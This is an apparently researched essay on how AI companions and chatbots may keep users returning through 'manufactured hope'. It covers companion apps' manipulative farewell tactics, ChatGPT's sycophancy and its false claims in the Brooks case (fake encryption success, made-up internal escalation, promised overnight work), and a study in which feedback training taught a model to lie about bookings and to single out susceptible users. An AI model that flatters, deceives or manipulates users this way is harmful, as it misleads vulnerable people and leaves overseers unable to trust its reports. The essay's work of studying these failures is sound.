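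It is also unclear whether BIMOBIMO planned any of this. A company could build blocking into a character so that quarrels use up free messages. A model playing a hot-tempered boyfriend could also produce blocking without being designed to, because people do it in stories and in real life. The study's account is only a few sentences long and doesn't include the number of quarrels, how long each lasted or how much she paid, all of which would be in the company's records.

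### What companions do when users say goodbye

A goodbye is the clearest sign a user can give that they want to end the conversation or the relationship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes. The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each of six apps. They call the farewells real, but a language model played the user. After a short, friendly exchange, it sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now," and the researchers recorded the app's answer.

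The replies contained six tactics for keeping the user from leaving. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) used at least one. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika and Character.AI in between. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellbeing, used none, and including its replies would lower the overall share to 31%.

Another version of the study gives a figure of about 43%. The lower figure is better because it matches the counts for the individual apps and De Freitas's April 2026 summary, which puts the share at "over one-third".

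The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. The software prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. Afterward, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages after goodbye | Average seconds after goodbye |
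|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Wishing the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
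| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

*(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)*

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, and the hint about one more thing worked best by far. The researchers describe the largest increase as up to 14 times, although the average number of messages in this experiment rose by slightly more. The hint added about three messages and less than 90 seconds to the conversation.

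Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, because people wrote back to object, but it didn't explain the extra time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, like the person who offered to come back after eight that evening when Jessie grabbed them by the arm.

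A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both lengths of chat, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship. It made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment.

These results probably overstate how well the hint would work on someone who really wanted to leave, since the software instructed participants to say goodbye. The comparison also favours the hint, because a neutral farewell ends the conversation, while anyone curious about the hint has to send at least one more message.

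The hint also seems to carry little risk for companies. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies. Neediness and restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the hint did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. Participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't seem to hold it against the app. De Freitas also reports that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they see an intention to manipulate them. The cruder tactics were easier to spot. Participants said the more aggressive replies made them feel angry, guilty or creeped out, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

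A chatbot that hints at "one more thing" raises hope within a single conversation by creating a small uncertainty and offering to resolve it if the user stays. The chatbot can usually keep this promise within seconds by saying something, so the hint is a teaser and not necessarily manufactured hope. It would become a relief cycle if the answer disappointed the user and led to another hint. The researchers did not report how often that happened.

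Unlike Small's story, the experiments compared people who got the promise with people who didn't. They show that a promise of something to come can prolong use, at least for a minute or two. It was the most effective tactic tested, but it appeared in only 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used these tactics.

### Interruptions that nobody planned

A companion can also become warm and cold by accident. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI relationships that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Platform changes and service interruptions affected how much control these users felt they had. Citing earlier research, Namvarpour and colleagues note that forgotten details, new models and outages can feel like disruptions to a relationship rather than technical faults.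 Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't protect users from grief or distress. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't show how common such experiences are.

Patchy memory may be the most frequent cause. Because providers fetch old notes only when they seem relevant, a character might ask about a user's sister by name on Monday and fail to recall her on Thursday. PID10 said that her boyfriend would "sometimes suddenly" bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that he had really remembered. If such moments are rewarding, patchy memory could provide unpredictable reinforcement for confiding in a companion. This is an inference, and nobody has tested whether patchy memory makes users more persistent than reliable memory does.

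Safety filters could have a stronger effect. A filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces some of the model's replies. Someone in a romantic chat might get an affectionate answer to one message and a stiff refusal to the next. If rewording the message sometimes brings the affection back, this too is close to a variable ratio schedule. Chen and Hiniker found that safety restrictions caused conflict when they disrupted relationships, but measuring this effect would require counting how often users tried again and how often it worked.

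When a provider changes the model, trying harder usually doesn't help. If the new version is colder for everyone, the user's situation is closer to extinction, in which the rewards stop. People may still come back to check. The relationships that Chen and Hiniker studied tended to break down when continuity was lost, and users often returned later or came to see the relationship differently.

These faults can be the point in the cycle where relief fails to arrive, but they can't manufacture hope on their own because none of them involves a promise. A character could manufacture hope by telling the user that its old self would be back by the weekend when it had no information about the provider's plans.

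### Allan Brooks and the formula

The best record of an assistant renewing a promise comes from Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi, because his young son had shown him a video about it. They talked for about 300 hours over the next 21 days. Brooks later gave The New York Times the entire transcript, which contains 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. DT Next republished the newspaper's investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

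ChatGPT called Brooks's vague ideas about mathematics revolutionary. When Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, it assured him that he was "not even remotely crazy". It suggested that their framework, which it called Chronoarithmics, might be worth millions. During the first week, he used up his free messages and paid for the $20 plan.

Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages, and when they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. This gave Brooks a new worry, because a formula that could break encryption would endanger the world's computer systems. At ChatGPT's urging, he wrote to security experts and government agencies, and his relief now depended on somebody qualified taking him seriously.

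Only one person replied, a mathematician at an American federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one agency was probably watching him. This went further than an ordinary excuse, such as that a soulmate was not ready to meet, because anyone who accepted it would see every unanswered email as further evidence that the discovery was important.

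ChatGPT also kept adding things to look forward to, including a levitation machine and a force-field vest that Brooks thought he could build for $400. His best friend, who was drawn in too, compared it to a television series with a new development every day. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested that ChatGPT's cliffhangers might have come from thrillers in its training data or from tuning for engagement. A promise about tomorrow could help with either of the goals that OpenAI's Andrea Vallone described, which are that people return regularly and that they not stay for hours.

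Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He finally described the work to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Gemini was probably not much more reliable than ChatGPT, because when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the conversation to continue, both endorsed his supposed breakthroughs as ChatGPT had. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Presenting the whole story at once to a system that had not taken part in it seems to have helped Brooks.

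The case meets most of the conditions for manufactured hope. Brooks came to want recognition and wealth, and later safety. ChatGPT promised all of these without grounds and renewed its promises when nobody answered. He had to keep talking to it to develop the framework, which existed mainly in the chat. The condition on prolonged use is harder to establish. ChatGPT also praised him constantly, so we can't tell how much longer the promises kept him there. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran automated tests on the transcript. Futurism reports that they flagged over 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and over 90% as affirming that he was unique.

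### Reports never sent and work never done

ChatGPT made a different kind of promise after Brooks realised that it had been feeding his delusions. It said it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now", according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). It then claimed repeatedly that it had submitted critical flags and that people at OpenAI would review the case. ChatGPT couldn't do any of this, but Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had gained the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

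These claims were false reassurance, but they don't clearly meet the definition of manufactured hope. They were baseless and offered relief to a distressed man more than once. However, a report to OpenAI would not have depended on Brooks staying in the chat, and neither Adler's findings nor the newspaper investigation shows that he stayed to wait for one.

False reassurance can still be dangerous if it stops someone from seeking real help. Brooks did seek help, contacting OpenAI's support staff himself. Adler found that their responses were mostly generic or irrelevant, including advice about personalisation settings. But one agent eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards.

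Earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT had claimed that it could work by itself while Brooks slept. The version he used couldn't do this. A promise of overnight work is more likely to bring someone back, because they expect a result in the morning. The investigation mentions only one such claim and doesn't describe what ChatGPT produced the next day, so the claim might have been an isolated error about ChatGPT's abilities or one of many promises that kept him returning.

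By late 2026, agents such as OpenAI's Dots could keep a promise like "I'll have it ready by morning." The promise is honest if the system has started the work and has a reasonable chance of finishing it.

### Six months of failed tests

Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, waited much longer for a result than Brooks or Small did. He told CBS News that he had asked ChatGPT for parenting advice in spring 2025, and that the conversation had turned to his own childhood trauma. ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. This gave him the idea of building a free chatbot to help other people with trauma. He spent six months and a lot of money on it, often working until 2 a.m. and starting again at 6, and he withdrew from his family.

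Whenever Nicholls tested the product, it didn't work. He would ask ChatGPT whether it was real, and the chatbot would answer, "Oh yeah, absolutely." He called this an "endless loop". He recognised what was happening only when he saw a television report about Brooks.

Of the cases reporters have described, this one comes closest to a relief cycle that lasted for months. Nicholls wanted something that worked, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that he had it, even after each failed test. Small gave up after two failures, while Nicholls went on for half a year. He may have continued because software often fails its first tests, which made a failure easier to accept than a soulmate who didn't turn up.

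The account is Nicholls's own recollection, and CBS News quotes no logs of the tests, so it is unclear how many there were or whether ChatGPT ever expressed doubts that he overlooked. He might also have kept going for other reasons, such as the money he had already spent or a wish to help people.

Most false claims that code works are ordinary errors. An assistant changes a line and says the bug is gone, but the user runs the program and gets the same error message. The assistant had some grounds for its claim, because its fixes often work. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the programs ChatGPT wrote for Brooks, told the reporters that language models asked to verify something with code will often "just cheat". An assistant that fakes a test has no grounds for its claim, even if the user never finds out.

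After five failed fixes, an assistant has much less reason to be sure about the sixth, and an honest one would say the whole approach might be wrong. If it keeps promising success with the same confidence, and users keep working because of that, the errors have become manufactured hope. Nicholls's story fits this description, if he remembers the answers correctly.

### What no study has followed

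No study has followed whole relief cycles over months. Chen and Hiniker studied long relationships, but nearly all the participants who shared their chats chose which excerpts to show. The goodbye experiments had comparison groups and exact measurements, but each participant spent less than half an hour with the chatbot. Brooks's transcript is complete, but it covers one man over three weeks, and nobody has published a list of the promises in it and what he did after each one failed.

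This leaves the most important link untested, the one between the promise and the person's return. Someone who returns after a broken promise may want the next promise, but they may also be lonely or used to chatting at that hour. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare what people do after a renewed promise with what similar people do after an honest admission or an ordinary friendly message.

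The cases that reach the public are also unusual. Small, Brooks and Nicholls all belong to a support group for people who have been through AI delusions, and they told their stories after their hopes had collapsed. Someone who left after the first broken promise would have little to tell a reporter, and someone still waiting may not think anything has gone wrong.

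## How training and business incentives could produce the pattern without a designer

Manufactured hope could arise without anyone intending it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted Micky Small to wait on a beach, or that BIMOBIMO wrote its boyfriend characters to pick quarrels. A model could learn to make promises because users reward them with good ratings or return visits. A company could test several versions of a product and keep the one that people use longest. A model could also imitate the tormented lovers of fiction, play one that a user wrote, or stick to a promise because it is already in the conversation. There is good evidence for parts of each process, but no study has shown any of them producing a whole relief cycle.

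### Learning from ratings

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot whether an estranged relative will call, and answers that name a date get more thumbs-ups than an honest "I can't know that". Training on those ratings then makes the model more likely to give hopeful answers, and the next round of training starts from that model. Users, like paid raters, rate the answers before the date arrives, so their ratings can't reflect whether the relative called.

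Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran this process on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small open model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model, which played the users. Within a few rounds, the trained model encouraged simulated therapy clients to take drugs or steal if they seemed to want encouragement. When only 2% of the clients would reward such answers, the model learned to identify those clients from their background details and gave nearly everyone else sound advice.

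Their booking test is closer to promised relief. A user asked the model to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Asking for more details implies that a booking is still possible, though the model has no reason to expect one. But the conversations lasted only two turns, which was too short for a promise to fail and the model to make it again.

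Even when ordinary safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then steered people away from booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change in the model's behavior.

These results came from simulated users and very short conversations. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and did little extra harm. They showed that feedback can teach a model to single out susceptible people, but not whether feedback from real users does so.

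### What real users' feedback taught models

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o accidentally made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode confirms that real ratings can push a model towards pleasing people, but not that they teach it to target particular users, because the flattery reached users in general.

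Training a chatbot to win users' approval can also make it more likely to say goodbye. In a Meta experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more of the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. The most strongly trained version got 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in role play, relationship support and companionship. But the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so the model had learned to write sign-offs, sometimes in answer to a greeting.

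Training on feedback therefore amplifies whatever tends to come just before the reward, which doesn't always produce a chatbot that clings to its users. When the reward was hearts, the behavior that came before it was a warm farewell. In one example from Han and colleagues, the higher-scoring reply to an unhappy user also said that tough times are temporary and that things can improve. That promise of relief is mild and vague enough to be fair, but the higher score suggests that ratings favor such promises.

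Return visits would be a more worrying reward, but they are hard to train on. If someone comes back on Sunday, any of several hundred sentences from the week before could be the reason, or none of them. Han and colleagues note that signals as slow as retention are difficult to model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how their colleagues at Meta used a faster signal for social chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They selected training examples partly by whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, so a chatbot's promise about Sunday would count only if the user replied in that time. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the researchers call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

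One possible fix is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the advice before rating it. Models trained this way were more useful than those trained on immediate reactions, and users stayed satisfied. A rater told that Sunday passed without a call would presumably rate the promise lower. But the tests covered only consultations, and the researchers expect longer chains of events to need a more elaborate method.

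Sycophancy was still a problem in 2026. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models agree with users more when the users' messages are emotional. The paper describes the system as strategically adjusting its replies to sustain engagement, but a model that had only learned to comfort upset people would behave the same way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes, as a mechanism to test, a loop in which agreeable replies bring users back, users disclose more, and a system then exploits what they disclosed.

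### Tests that last a week

Product tests compare whole versions of a model, so they can show which version brings more people back without tracing any visit to a particular sentence. If that version also makes more promises, a company that picks it to increase return visits will also increase the number of promises users receive.

The same GPT-4o update shows how this can go wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company tested several candidate versions on users, who liked the one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained immediately, and within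 days the company went back to the March version, GG.

HH can't have caused most of what happened to the people in the news reports, because Small's second appointment and all three weeks of Allan Brooks's mathematics came after the rollback, when GG was the default again. Sam Altman had complained that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding were a reason to keep it.

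In Meta's tests, Nie and colleagues compared each new model with the old one for seven days, which leaves little time for a promise to fail. Seven of the eight models they deployed raised engagement. The best one increased a measure of how regularly people used it by 8.8% and a measure of how much they used it by 19.4%. Over the project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The researchers didn't count hopeful predictions, so it's unclear whether these were part of the rise. Small's two appointments were almost four weeks apart, so a seven-day test between them would have recorded her as a satisfied user.

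Tests can also stop a bad model. Meta's twelfth version scored unusually well with the program trained to predict users' preferences, but users engaged with it slightly less, and the team became more cautious. This safeguard works only when a fault lowers engagement. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that the measurements themselves may be the risk in the case of manipulation, because manipulation works through the same outcomes that a system tuned for engagement or acceptance is built to increase.

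### Lovers in the training data

Fictional lovers often get jealous, disappear or miss trains. A missed meeting usually leads to an explanation and another meeting, because otherwise the story would be over. A model trained on many such stories may well produce an excuse and a new date when a user reports that nobody came to a planned meeting, even if training never rewarded engagement.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list training data among the possible causes of traits such as attachment anxiety, alongside commercial incentives, short design cycles and efforts to make characters believable. They don't test these hypotheses. In an early case from 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Imitation of training data fits this case fairly well, since Microsoft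 had no obvious commercial reason to want such behavior.

Users also create tormented characters, and models have become better at playing them. Nie and colleagues report that in conversations where testers mildly challenged the character, the share of replies that broke its instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. This is mostly an improvement, since someone who writes a gentle character gets a gentle one. But a character written as a jealous boyfriend is also more likely to stay jealous when the user objects.

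### Promises already in the conversation

Once a promise is in the conversation, it becomes part of the text the model has to continue. If the user asks whether the promised soulmate is really coming, a character who has been certain for weeks will most likely say yes. If she doesn't arrive, an excuse fits the character better than a confession that she never existed. The model might therefore renew the promise even if user ratings had played no part in its training.

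Nie and colleagues found a minor version of this in their models, which overused expressions such as "OMG" and "mind blown", partly because they tended to copy quirks already in the prompt. When the team cleaned up the training examples and prompts, repeated phrases fell by 60% in live use. Copying a catchphrase is much simpler than standing by a prediction, so this gives only modest support for the idea that a model keeps making promises because it has made them before.

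Memory could carry a promise into a new chat. A stored note that the user is meeting her soulmate on 24 May doesn't show that the chatbot invented the meeting, so in the next chat it may treat the meeting as something she reported. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,026 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. The study didn't measure whether the model repeated old promises.

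Safeguards have more trouble interrupting the pattern in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections could degrade as a conversation went on. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped test the newer GPT-5 that October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model gave distressed users much better advice but couldn't detect harmful patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

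These processes probably work together. Fiction can supply the first promise, and the conversation can renew it, as soon as a model is released and before it has received any ratings. Ratings and product tests then affect whether the habit spreads or dies out. If so, a provider that dropped every engagement target could still have some manufactured hope to deal with.

### When deferring relief pays

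This illustration doesn't come from any study. Suppose a user returns after each session with the same probability, r. The expected number of sessions is then 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

If the chatbot solves the user's problem and leaves a 0.5 chance of another visit, the provider can expect 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 sessions. If it delays relief and this raises the chance to 0.8, the provider can expect 5. If broken promises anger the user and lower the chance to 0.4, the provider can expect only about 1.7 and does better by solving the problem.

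In practice, the user would feel hope first and anger later. Suppose the chance that the user returns is 0.8 after each of the first three sessions, then falls permanently to 0.2 when the promise visibly fails. The expected total is still about 3.1 sessions, more than the 2 from solving the problem, because most of the visits happen before the user gets angry. Damage to the provider's reputation could reverse this advantage. If each such user put off one other customer who would have had two sessions, the provider would be left with a net total of about 1.1 sessions.

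Susceptible users may also be too few to show up in the averages. If everyone has 2 sessions when the problem is solved, and deferral raises that to 5 for only 2% of users, average use rises by 3%, which a company might welcome. If deferral instead angers those 2% and they average 1.7 sessions, average use falls by 0.3%, which a week-long test could easily miss.

More sessions don't always mean more profit, since heavy use can cost a provider money under a flat subscription. The incentive to delay relief is strongest where a company judges its models by how often users return.

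### Whether lost customers correct it

Someone who trusts the market would point to April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering model, users mocked it, and the company withdrew it within days. Some of the people in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) used chatbots only for practical tasks once they noticed the sycophancy. In Meta's data, people who gave more thumbs-downs on their first day were less likely to be active in their second week. De Freitas also found that clingy farewells can make people angry.

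Novelty also wears off. Kirk and colleagues compared warm, relationship-seeking versions of their model with cold ones. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4. A company that tested for a month would see less reason to prefer the warm versions than one that tested for a day, so longer tests might solve some of the problem. But whether people stay depends on more than how engaging they find each conversation.

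The case against relying on the market is stronger, at least for manufactured hope, because customers can punish only the faults they recognise. Anyone could see that HH was absurd when it replied to a user's proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But when a promised soulmate fails to appear at a bookstore, only one person is disappointed, weeks after the promise, and that person may be too embarrassed to mention it.

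Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly logical user who suspects the chatbot of sycophancy and tries to allow for it. The user quickly sees through a very sycophantic chatbot, but a more moderate one can still lead them into false beliefs. This result comes from a mathematical model, and real people aren't ideal reasoners, but it suggests that competition could remove the crudest flattery and leave subtler flattery in place.

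Customers sometimes demand the riskier product. Some users complained that GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, felt cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again, though only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI was willing to disappoint them this time, which was easier because there were so few of them.

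The people who most need relief may have no other source of it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that people turn to chatbots because they can't get other care, and that heavy use can then displace therapy and friendships. These users may stay after a disappointment that would make others cancel. Companies probably fix faults that appear quickly, are obvious and affect many users, because those faults lose them customers and bring bad publicity. Promised relief can fail slowly and in private, so there is little reason to expect the same correction.

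### What providers disclose

Meta has been fairly open about its aims. Nie and colleagues write that they optimised their models directly for engagement, and they describe the training in detail, though they don't say exactly which activity their measure of depth adds up. They also call the development of conversational models largely opaque, and name Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika among the products that attract millions of users. Knox and colleagues note an older exception, the Chinese companion XiaoIce, whose developers openly optimised it for engagement.

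OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in the April 2025 update, and that it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use when it tests its products. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company also tracks whether people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. This is a reasonable measure for a tool, but by this measure Small's return after the beach would be a success. OpenAI has promised to check for sycophancy before release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when test results look good.

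In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each reward or say whether it has ever used return visits as a reward. Neither that account nor Meta's papers report what users did after a prediction failed. Even without a plan, the risk didn't surprise everyone. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had raised concerns about Replika's use of its technology in 2020. She later said the harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

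## What long-term use does to attachment and wellbeing

If manufactured hope works as described so far, people should keep going back to chatbots that don't make them better off. Testing this requires measuring both how strongly people are drawn back and whether they benefit, and most studies measure only one. It also helps to separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can long for the next session while enjoying each one less. A chatbot that people want more and like less would fit the theory, although habit or loneliness could produce the same result without any promises from the chatbot.

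### A month with a warm or a cold model

The most detailed evidence comes from a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which 2,028 British adults had a short chat with a model every weekday. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in users and shows an interest in them, while a model at the other extreme is cold and formal.

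Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control precisely how relationship-seeking the model was. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers. They trained a second list, the steering vector, to represent relationship-seeking, using pairs of friendly and detached replies. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they replaced the model's own list, h, with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Participants got one of five doses between −1 (coldest) and +1 (warmest). Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to stop following them. When simulated users asked for less friendliness, models following written instructions became less friendly by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models hardly changed.

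The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. People weren't randomly assigned to the month-long study or the single conversation, so comparisons between the two are weaker.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
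|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | 7.4 points higher | The warm versions' lead shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood (0–100) | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
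| Emotional health (standard deviations) | No difference (0.00) | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health (standard deviations) | No clear difference (0.04) | Measured only at the start and end |

Participants enjoyed warm models less over time but became sadder about leaving them. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it looks more like a reaction to loss than a craving that built up steadily, though either could make it hard to leave.

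Enjoyment, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest model somewhat off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the study's model at λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the level people found most appealing.

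At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of chats as after a single chat. This is useful evidence because it records what people did, not just what they said they felt. But it doesn't show that warmth causes attachment, because similar numbers of people, on average, said goodbye to warm and cold models. Many said goodbye even to the coldest model, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards.

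Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how each person's liking and wanting had changed. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while liking fell. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. Among people who also discuss emotional topics, the estimate is one more in every 11. They call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, which is a strong term for changes over four weeks in people who used the model for less than an hour a week.

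The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a measure of emotional health, and those on loneliness and social contact into a measure of social health. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm. Warm models improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this effect shrank over the month.

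People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, so the emotional conversations didn't necessarily do harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations may have taken up time people could have spent on something that helped them more.

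These findings fit the theory's claim that attachment can grow without benefit. The trial provides much less evidence about whether people return, because participants had agreed to come back every weekday. It also wasn't designed to test promises of relief. People can evidently become attached to a pleasant chatbot without being promised anything, so a user's attachment is not evidence of manufactured hope.

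*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an older study with a different result, in which Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to get to know a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. The participants became less attracted to it, confided in it less and didn't come to see it as a friend. Mitsuku was built before today's language models and was much worse at conversation, which may be why people's desire to use it fell along with their liking for it.

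### Relief that lasts for an evening

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that companions help. In one experiment, according to its abstract, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much it would help them.

De Freitas and colleagues then had people use an AI companion every day for a week. Participants were less lonely after each session than before it, although the effect was small (0.2 standard deviations), and on most days they were also less lonely than a control group that didn't use the chatbot. But loneliness also declined in the control group over the week. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have made people in the control group feel that somebody cared. The chatbot's clear benefit was therefore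 the relief right after a session.

beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* summarises a longer comparison by Li, Folk and colleagues. For two weeks, 296 students in their first term at university chatted with a very supportive chatbot, texted another student or wrote a short journal entry. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026).

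These results can both be right. A chatbot may make someone less lonely for an evening but no less lonely two weeks later, whereas a fellow student can become a friend, which changes the rest of the week. Brief relief has some value, but it also rewards the user for opening the app, and would do so even if their life never improved.

People in long AI relationships often report bigger benefits than the trials have measured. Several of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said their companions had helped them through a crisis or between therapy sessions. One woman said having her companion around made her more emotionally stable and helped her keep taking her medication. One man found his companion's advice on stress so useful that he gave up his medication and therapy. He considered this a success, and it may have been, but we can't tell from an interview whether he was well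 enough to stop.

The 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). People who spent longer talking to ChatGPT were somewhat lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers didn't randomly assign the extra time, so it may not have caused these differences. Someone having a bad month might have talked for longer, for example. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* notes, so changes during the trial might have happened anyway.

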